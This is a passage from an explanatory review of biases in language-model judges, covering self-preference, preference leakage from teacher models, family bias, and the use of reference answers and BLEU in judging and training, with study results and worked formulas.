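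### Does the judge prefer predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed the other explanation in 2024, using a measure called perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its average surprise at a text of n tokens is

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

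and perplexity is e raised to the power H. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. Models usually assign low perplexity to their own writing.

Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave low-perplexity texts higher scores than human raters did, no matter who wrote them. A judge with this bias would favour its own answers without recognising them, as well as answers from any other model with a similar style.

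If judges prefer predictable text, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant might strengthen that preference. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through that training. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family.

Supervised fine-tuning made Zephyr's stories more predictable. Their average surprisal under the raw OLMo-2 model fell from 2.105 before training to 1.581 after it, a drop in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9.

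To measure the judges' taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini fitted

$$p = a + b\,(H_1 - H_2) + c\,(\log L_1 - \log L_2)$$

where p is the probability that the judge picks story 1, H is a story's surprise and L its length. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. When they asked which story was "better", b moved from −0.057 to −0.069 for OLMo-2 over the whole of training, and from +0.024 to +0.076 for Zephyr. The first change is tiny, and the second is in the wrong direction for the theory. At most, the data allow training to have raised the chance of picking the more predictable story by about 2.7 percentage points for an average pair, and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

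The choice of question mattered more than predictability. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", none of the trained judges could reliably distinguish a story from the same words in random order. One judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

This is good evidence that training didn't give these small models a strong preference for predictable stories. It is weaker evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation of self-preference, because no judge evaluated stories from its own model family. That explanation also concerns how predictable the text is to the judge itself, but the surprise scores came from the raw models.

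Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to create the pairs a proper test needs, equal in quality but different in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Making its word choice more random did, but one of the four such stories they read contradicted itself about whether a river existed, so a judge could be right to reject such a story.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results are also evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since each judge should have found its own selections familiar but did not favour them. Their test is limited, because every selection used sentences from the same list, so no model's phrasing could stand out. Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity more directly and found that perplexity was less closely related to self-preference than recognition or answer length was. Familiarity may well contribute,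 but these newer results support it less than the 2024 study did.

### When the judge receives a reference

A reference answer from another source could limit self-preference by replacing the judge's own idea of the right answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B as both candidates and judges. Each model answered 100 questions from each of three datasets. All three models and three human annotators then judged every answer as true or false with the dataset's reference answer in view.

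The results show little sign of favouritism. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges' majority verdict was stricter than the annotators' for all three models:

| Candidate | Correct according to annotators | Correct according to judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 55% | 48% |

On the other two datasets, the judges' majority vote didn't give any model a higher score than the annotators did either. But two judges could have outvoted a third that favoured itself.

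This seems to conflict with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges usually did worse with their own reference on questions they had got wrong. The two studies differ in who wrote the references. Badshah and Sajjad's came from the datasets, so when GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer, the reference contradicted it. If GPT-3.5 had written the references, its answers, including the wrong ones, would mostly have matched them. It could then have scored close to 100% on TruthfulQA, where the annotators gave it 46%.

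An independent reference helps because it can differ from the judge's own answer. A reference written by the judge only makes explicit the standard it would have applied anyway. Even an independent reference constrains the judge less when answers are open-ended, because the judge can accept all the facts in the reference and still prefer its own way of presenting them. Badshah and Sajjad used factual questions, which left little room for that preference.

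## When the judge is related to the student's teacher

A judge that favours its own answers may favour its students' answers too. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this and named the bias. By its definition, preference leakage occurs when a judge, because it is related to the student's teacher, gives the student a higher average score than an equally capable, unrelated judge would.

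The judge can be related to the student's teacher in three ways. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, either as a fine-tuned version of it or by training on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT, and share much of their design and training data.

### Three teachers that also judge

Li and colleagues took 30,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3 70B each answer them. They then fine-tuned two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, which gave six students. Neither base model had been instruction-tuned, a process that often uses other models' outputs and could have introduced another teacher's style.

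The students answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0. For each pair of students with the same base model, the two teachers compared the students' answers directly.

Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to teacher i's student. The preference leakage score for teachers i and j is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{WR(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

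where A_i is the average win rate of i's student under the two judges, and A_j is the same for j's student. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%. Both students average 50%, and each judge puts its own student 10 points above that, which is a fifth of 50, so the score is 20%. If the judges agree on the win rates, the score is zero, even when one student is much better than the other.

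In one of the real comparisons, on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's. Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student 36.8%, so each judge ranked its own student first. The averages are 45.95% and 54.05%, and the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9.15}{45.95} + \frac{9.15}{54.05}\right) = 18.4\%$$

When the students are closely matched, the score nearly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates, which is 18.3 points here. That gap combines both judges' biases, so if the judges are equally biased, a score of 20% means each adds about 10 points to its own student's win rate.

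| Teachers and judges | Base model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
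| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini shows a large bias, and a bootstrap test on Arena-Hard found that the bias scores for these pairs were all significantly above zero. The pair of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 shows almost no bias. Rewording the judges' instructions preserved this pattern but changed the size of the biases. For example, the Arena-Hard bias score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

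Gemini may be responsible for most of the bias. If each judge gave its own student a fixed bonus, the three Mistral averages would imply bonuses of about 20 points from Gemini, 4 from GPT-4o and −4 from LLaMA. Li and colleagues also had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini was again the most biased judge, and LLaMA the least, when measured against the annotators' majority choices.

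But fixed bonuses don't explain the results for a fourth teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score of 10.4% with GPT-4o implies a bonus of about 7 points and so a score of about 27% with Gemini, but the actual score was 11.8%. A judge's bias therefore seems to depend on the opponent too, perhaps because some teachers' students write more alike than others.

As with self-preference, some of the measured bias could be a legitimate difference in taste, and the annotators covered too few questions to settle this.

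Three of the four comparisons that involve Gemini scored higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Arena-Hard's questions are harder or of a different kind. Another possible reason is that Arena-Hard's judge normally writes its own reference, so here the student's teacher would have written it. Li and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

### Closer relations and larger biases

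To compare the three relations, Li and colleagues used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance case, a Mistral student of each judge generated the training answers for a new Mistral student. The bias hardly fell, even though the new student never trained on the judge's own text. An evaluator who checked only the source of those answers would find another Mistral model and miss the link to the judge.

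The judges from the same series were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and those from a different series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older models are also weaker judges, so some of the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% could come from random errors in their verdicts, which would reduce any measured preference.

The bias also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. When Li and colleagues mixed these answers with human-written or other synthetic data, they found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

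Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied the family relation without training any students. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from models in the same four families, but never their own. With 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two orders and four judges, this gave 9,312 judgments. Their measure for family f is

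$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

where P(j, f) is the average share of support that judge j gives to candidate f. Like the leakage score, it keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7%, which is 7.6 points more than the 42.1% Yi got from the other three judges. But it gave the other families 50.1% on average, so that comparison would make it look unbiased. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 62.0%, also 7.6 points more than the other judges' 54.4%. Because it gave the other families 46.0%, the same comparison would show a bias of 16 points.

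All four families gained from their own judge, by an average of 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human preferences on the 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed did not reduce the effect. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which may have hidden some of the bias.

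These results support familiarity as an explanation more strongly than the self-preference studies did. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family. Adjusting for this cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction doesn't establish a cause. A judge may find an answer predictable and also have good reasons to prefer it.

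After controlling for answer quality, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT and Claude judges were biased towards models from their own families, but found no such bias in Llama or Mistral judges. Llama also had the smallest lift in Awuni and colleagues' study.

A small check with newer models gave mixed results. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded AI-written explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On task accuracy, Gemini's explanations led GPT-5.4's by 12 points under the GPT judge and 23 under the Gemini judge, as family bias would predict. On description quality, the lead was 12 points under the GPT judge and 9 under the Gemini judge.

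### Training on answers, verdicts or examples

The premise that some training methods produce more imitation than others had only indirect support so far. Li and colleagues tested it by giving Mistral models the teachers' help in three ways:

| Method | What the model received from the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers to copy | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
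| DPO | Verdicts on pairs of answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | Four answers to read | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

For DPO, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written data. The teacher then chose the better of two answers to each instruction, and the model trained on those choices. They suggest that DPO leaks less because training on pairs reduces memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the DPO students learned from the teacher's choices and never copied its answers. DPO could leak much more if the teacher wrote the preferred answers. So could Shi and colleagues' procedure, in which students copied DeepSeek-V3's answers before DPO began.

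Li and colleagues did not compare the three methods with one another, but their scores allow a rough estimate of a related judge's effect on each. If both judges contribute equally to each score, a related judge raises the win rate of a fine-tuned student by about 12 points and that of a DPO student by about 3, and lowers that of a model with examples in its prompt by about 1.

Suppose the fine-tuned model and the DPO model each face the same opponent, which learned from an unrelated teacher. The fine-tuned model should win 50% of the time and the DPO model 55%. The related judge would give them win rates of about 62% and 58%, so the developer would choose the worse method. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning would score higher unless DPO was better by more than about 9 points. The actual threshold depends on the judge. If Gemini causes most of the bias, as the earlier estimate suggests,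 a Gemini judge could reverse larger gaps and a GPT-4o judge only smaller ones.

Copying a teacher can work less well than reinforcement learning. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to imitate one with 27 billion. Its average on ten text benchmarks, most of them with definite answers, fell from 25.2 to about 23. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the average to 28.7. These are accuracy scores, so they can't be compared directly with win rates, but a judge related to the teacher could hide a similar loss on open-ended tasks if it rewarded the teacher's style.

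The inferred bias is largest, about 13 points, when a fine-tuned model is compared with a model given examples in its prompt. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) made this comparison for a small model that summarises news. The three judges came from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, outside the families of both the teacher and the student, and graded each summary against the article instead of the teacher's summary. The fine-tuned model passed 4.9 percentage points more of the quality checks than the model with examples. Because that lead is smaller than the inferred bias, it would be hard to trust if the teacher had been the judge.

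### What the judges respond to

To test whether surface features cause the bias, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before judging. Each rewrite was meant to remove one feature and keep the content. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA | LLaMA and Gemini |
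|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing the style cut the bias score by almost half. Changing the wording cut it by more than a third, though Li and colleagues describe that effect as minor. For LLaMA and Gemini, every change had less effect and the bias mostly remained.

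Rewriting also makes all the answers sound more like Qwen, whichever feature it targets. A control rewrite that targets no particular feature would show how much of the drop comes from this alone. Li and colleagues removed only one feature at a time, so we can't tell whether removing all three would eliminate the bias or whether some of it comes from content.

The judges apparently don't need to recognise their students to favour them. When the judges were shown two answers and asked which came from a model trained on their data, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and LLaMA 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. With single answers, their accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 53.2%. But after training, BERT, a much smaller model, correctly identified which of the three teachers' students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

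BERT's accuracy is good evidence that student models pick up traits from their teachers. The judges' failure is harder to interpret, since a model may be unable to predict how its students would write and still respond to a familiar style.

Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. This fits the idea that style matters less when an answer is simply right or wrong. Li and colleagues end their discussion of this result by placing the stronger effect in "objective questions", which is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the result and their own conclusion.

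### Attempts to correct the judge

To test remedies, Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the target model, and they measured

$$\text{error bias} = \frac{\text{opponent's wins given to the target}}{\text{opponent's wins}} - \frac{\text{target's wins given to the opponent}}{\text{target's wins}}$$

where people's choices decide who really won. If the judge wrongly gives the target 30 of the opponent's 100 wins, and gives the opponent 12 of the target's 100, the error bias is 18 points. A judge that makes both mistakes equally often scores zero, however inaccurate it is.

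| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and corrects the judge's scores for it. It was the only method that clearly helped. Applying the same correction to every comparison made the bias worse, perhaps because the bias varies with the kind of question. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

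Paraphrasing didn't help here, although rewriting reduced leakage in the earlier test. The earlier rewrites each targeted a specific feature, and the two tests measured bias differently.

The paper is also unclear about whose advantage the table measures. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, but the appendix describes pairs of GPT-4 against such a student. If the appendix is right, the table mainly shows self-preference. Contextual calibration might still work for preference leakage, but this result wouldn't show that it does.

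### Judges that learned from the teacher

Li and colleagues' inheritance test covered teachers that descended from the judge. Judges that descend from the teacher are also common, because developers often train small, cheap judges on a stronger model's evaluations. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written feedback. For comparison, they trained other copies on GPT-3.5's and Qwen2.5-7B's evaluations of the same answers.

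The researchers tested the judges on pairs where GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer, such as one that was off topic or contained factual errors, and another model had written a better one. They also measured how often each judge agreed with human preferences on ordinary MT-Bench pairs.

| Source of the judge's training | Chose the better answer over GPT-4's flawed one | Agreed with people on MT-Bench |
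|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% |

The judge that learned from GPT-4 chose GPT-4's flawed answers, which were designed to fool judges, 82% of the time. Most of that failure isn't due to its training, since the untrained model chose them 68% of the time. But learning from GPT-4 made the judge worse on these pairs while making it better on ordinary ones. An evaluator who checked only its general agreement with people would have missed the problem.

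Liu and colleagues then kept only the training examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had picked the same winner, so that the two judges differed only in the feedback they learned from. The gap between the judges shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0. They conclude that the verdicts and the feedback both carry the bias. But on a second training set the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3, so the evidence is stronger for the feedback than for the verdicts.

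Their remedy adds an assistant model with no preference for GPT-4. The assistant helps to filter out doubtful verdicts, lists serious flaws in both answers, and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to account for them. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the judge chose the better answer 39.1% of the time and agreed with people on 71.5% of MT-Bench pairs. The judge still preferred GPT-4's flawed answers in most cases.

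A judge from another developer can therefore still be related to the teacher. Mistral made the base model in this experiment, but the trained judge had partly learned GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-4's own answers, but since students copy their teacher's style, such a judge would plausibly favour GPT-4's students too.

### Public leaderboards and benchmarks

Evidence from real leaderboards is much weaker. Li and colleagues compared rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, with those on LMArena, where the public votes. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher.

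The comparison covered 41 models, so a shift of 1.33 places across three of them could easily be chance. The two sites also use different questions. Li and colleagues chose these leaderboards partly because few developers disclose whose outputs they trained on, which makes larger comparisons difficult.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of one source filling several roles. It tests AI agents that search the web and write long reports, on 100 tasks set by experts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reference reports came from Google's Deep Research agent, which ran on the same model and was also one of the agents tested.

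The judge scores the candidate's report and the reference on the same criteria, and the final score is

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{candidate}}}{S_{\text{candidate}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

so a report as good as the reference gets 0.5, or 50 on the benchmark's scale. Gemini's agent came first with 48.88, and OpenAI's came second with 46.98. A score near 50 is what one would expect when an agent competes with earlier reports from the same product.

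This arrangement could favor Gemini, but it doesn't show that Gemini benefited. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary web search scored only 35.12, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40.67, so belonging to the judge's family did not guarantee a good result. The references also improved the judge's agreement with experts. On 50 tasks with human ratings, the judge agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs with the reference and 66.6% without it, while the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%. Du and colleagues did not report how the ranking would change with another author's references. The top two agents are only 1.9 points apart, so different references could change their order.

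*FS-Researcher* (2026), which presents a newer research agent, also used the Gemini judge and Gemini references, as *DeepResearch Bench* recommends. In May 2026, the benchmark's project page announced GPT-5.5 as the new official judge because Google was retiring Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement does not mention new reference reports. If the references stay the same, Gemini's agent is still compared with reports from its own product, while OpenAI's agent is now scored by a judge from its own model family.

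## Where matching a reference works, in judging and in training

Resemblance to a reference can still be a good guide to quality. Besides the guided prompt described earlier, Shi and colleagues tried one that asks the judge only which of two answers is more similar to GPT-4o's reference. The table shows how often judges chose the answer that people had preferred, averaged over five datasets with 1,385 pairs in total:

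| Judges | No reference | Pick the more similar answer | Guided use of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 judges | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| Judges up to 9 billion parameters | 70.5% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| The two 70-billion-class judges | 82.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, with its own references | 86.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |

Looking for similarity gave the 11 judges 4.0 of the 5.4 points that the guided prompt gained. But the similarity prompt tells the judge to work out how the reference meets the instruction, and to ignore shared words and format in an answer that doesn't meet it, so a judge that follows the prompt will mostly compare substance. A prompt that counted style equally might do worse.

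Matching a reference helps less as the judge gets closer in ability to the reference's author. Small judges gained 4.1 points from looking for similarity, and the two large ones gained 0.4. The 0.4 is best read as no gain, because those two judges' scores without a reference differ by about two points between the paper's tables. GPT-4o lost 2.2 points when it judged responses by their similarity to its own answers.

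Weak references did little harm under the guided prompt. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B chose the response humans preferred 83.2% of the time without a reference and 85.6% of the time with a reference from GPT-4o. With references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model than the judge, it did so 83.4% of the time.

### Why similarity works, and which candidates it fails

Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right. If the reference is also right, a judge that looks for the closer match will pick the right answer. If the reference is wrong, the right answer can't match it. The wrong answer may repeat the reference's mistake, in which case the judge picks it. Otherwise neither answer matches and the judge has to guess. The judge's accuracy is then

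$$r + (1 - r)\,\frac{1 - s}{2}$$

where r is the share of references that are right and s is the chance that the wrong answer repeats a wrong reference's mistake. With a strong author r is high, and the second term hardly matters.

In the example with 100 questions, the teacher was right on 80, so r is 0.8. The judge is right 88% of the time if the wrong answer comes from an unrelated model that repeats one in five of the teacher's mistakes, and 82% of the time if it comes from the teacher's student, which repeats 79% of them. In a dataset where one pair in ten had a student's wrong answer, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points, but all the extra errors would favour the student.

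High average agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of how a judge scores models that learned from the reference author. Shi and colleagues don't report separate results for candidates that learned from GPT-4o, or for candidates better than it. Their MT-Bench pairs date from 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so its references were mostly helping the judge rank answers from weaker models. A developer testing the strongest model available has no stronger model to write the references.

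### Counting shared words

A judge model can use its own knowledge even when its instructions are to look for similarity. BLEU can't, so it gives a purer test of resemblance. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

where p_n is the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also appear in a reference. B is 1 for a candidate longer than the reference. For a shorter one it is e raised to the power 1 − (reference length / candidate length), so an 80-word answer to a 100-word reference keeps 78% of its score.

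*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU with users' votes on 889 pairs of chatbot answers. With references from five strong models, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the users' choice in 74.2% of pairs. Always picking the longer answer matched the users' choice in 65.1%. Two reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers, matched it in 76.7% and 77.6%.

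One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer had the figure of 6.1 billion and the language headings in common with the reference, and its BLEU score was 0.18, against 0.10 for the other answer. The shared words included the facts and the format that the user had asked for. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

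The best model didn't always write the best reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, but one from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 69.5%. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched words outweighed the useful ones. References from the small Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer.

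### Copying DeepSeek-V3, then matching it

If resemblance to a good reference usually means a better answer, training a model to seek it should improve the model. Shi and colleagues' two students copied DeepSeek-V3's answers and then judged their own against them for DPO. For comparison, other copies of the students went through DPO with a different way of choosing the preferred answer: self-judging without a reference, a reward model called ArmoRM, or one of two automatic similarity metrics. All scores are win rates against GPT-4's answers, in percent:

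| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, self-judging without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
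| Then DPO, self-judging with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The training is circular, because the judge during DPO was the student model, which had just learned to write like the references' author. If the student gave its own outputs rising scores, that would be little evidence that they had improved.

The final test avoids that circularity, since GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard, both without seeing the references. But these OpenAI judges may still favor DeepSeek-V3's style. They give its own answers win rates of 84.8% and 94.9%. Shi and colleagues report no human ratings of the students, and outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek-V3 learned from OpenAI's models.

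Comparing self-judging with and without the reference is more reliable, because both versions of the student had already copied DeepSeek-V3. The reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, and the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. For Llama on AlpacaEval, copying added 28.9 points, self-judging another 13.6 and the reference only 5.6. The gains were largest on programming and mathematics, where a judge can use a reference to tell whether an answer is right.

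Resemblance to a reference helped somewhat even without a judge. Choosing answers by ROUGE raised Arena-Hard scores by about 10 points over fine-tuning alone, but raised AlpacaEval scores by only 2 to 3. Having the model judge its own answers without a reference still beat both similarity metrics on every test.

In a follow-up experiment, Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama training with references from GPT-4o-mini. This test was less independent because the Arena-Hard judge was GPT-4o, a closely related model. Showing the reference during self-judging now added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Preference leakage could explain the larger gain, but much of it may instead be due to an unusually weak comparison model. The student that judged itself without a reference gained only 1.0 point on Arena-Hard over fine-tuning, compared with 11.6 in the DeepSeek-V3 experiment. Using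 a judge from another developer would help separate the two explanations.

### BLEU as a reward

Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to each instruction, and each answer i with reward R_i gets

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

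Training then makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. The student learns only which of its own answers came closest to the reference and never copies the reference itself.

The students trained on 5,000 instructions where the starting model had scored lowest on BLEU. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results on four benchmarks, with these averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
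|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model for two student models and slightly beat it for the third. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the references supplied useful information. But plain copying of the references matched or beat BLEU when both had the same number of training steps.

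People wrote about 45% of the references in the pool, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The judge therefore came from the same developer as some of those models. Two other checks avoid that link. Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not helped to set up the comparison, compared 120 answers from the larger Qwen model trained with BLEU against answers from its counterpart trained with a reward model. One rated the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Ties count in its favour, so the second figure could mean that it lost slightly more often than it won. An automatic fact-checker that uses web searches scored the BLEU version as more factual on two sets of questions and about equal on a third.

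Some of the students' phrasing came from somewhere other than the references. After BLEU training, the larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references did. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a habit the model already had. This fits the finding that DPO leaks less than fine-tuning, since both GRPO and Shi and colleagues' form of DPO select among the student's own answers.

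Who wrote the references mattered more in training than in judging. In a smaller run with 1,000 instructions, the mixed human and model references gave an average score of 45.3. Claude's references gave 42.4, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B's gave 41.9. Gemini's long references gave 34.6, barely above the starting model. Their length probably caused the low score, so that result alone doesn't show that matching a reference fails.

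### References made from the student's own attempts

A student can also supply its own reference. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the student answers a question eight times and a frozen copy of the starting model merges the attempts into one answer. For open-ended questions, the frozen copy then turns the merged answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o checks each attempt against these criteria, and the attempt's reward is the share it meets.

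Jayalath and colleagues tested three small models on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations, with criteria written by physicians. They also tried a simpler reward, in which GPT-4o decided whether each attempt was equivalent to the merged answer:

| Model | Before training | Merged answers before training | Trained on equivalence | Trained on criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
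| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Rewarding Llama only for answers equivalent to the reference made it worse than before training. A good medical answer can differ from the reference in many ways, and a strict yes-or-no verdict counts every such answer as a failure. Scoring against separate criteria gives partial credit and doesn't require particular wording. The reference still mattered, since Llama scored 0.38 when the criteria drew on it and 0.34 when they were based on the question alone.

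On HealthBench and a set of mathematics problems, the trained students beat their original merged answers in five of six cases. The reference improves along with the attempts merged into it, which made this easier than it would have been with a fixed reference. Progress stopped when a student's attempts became so alike that merging them added little.

These references can pass on the student's own consistent mistakes, though not an outside teacher's style. GPT-4o scored both the training and the HealthBench test, so a habit that it scores too generously would earn credit in both. The physicians' criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it. The mathematics test used a separate answer key, and accuracy on that test rose from 0.70 to 0.78 for Gemma, 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.42 to 0.56 for Llama.

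### What a student learns from its judge

A reward can improve answers to the training questions without teaching anything that carries over to new ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each student answered short factual questions or wrote "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so guessing scored higher on average than abstaining only if the student was right more than half the time.

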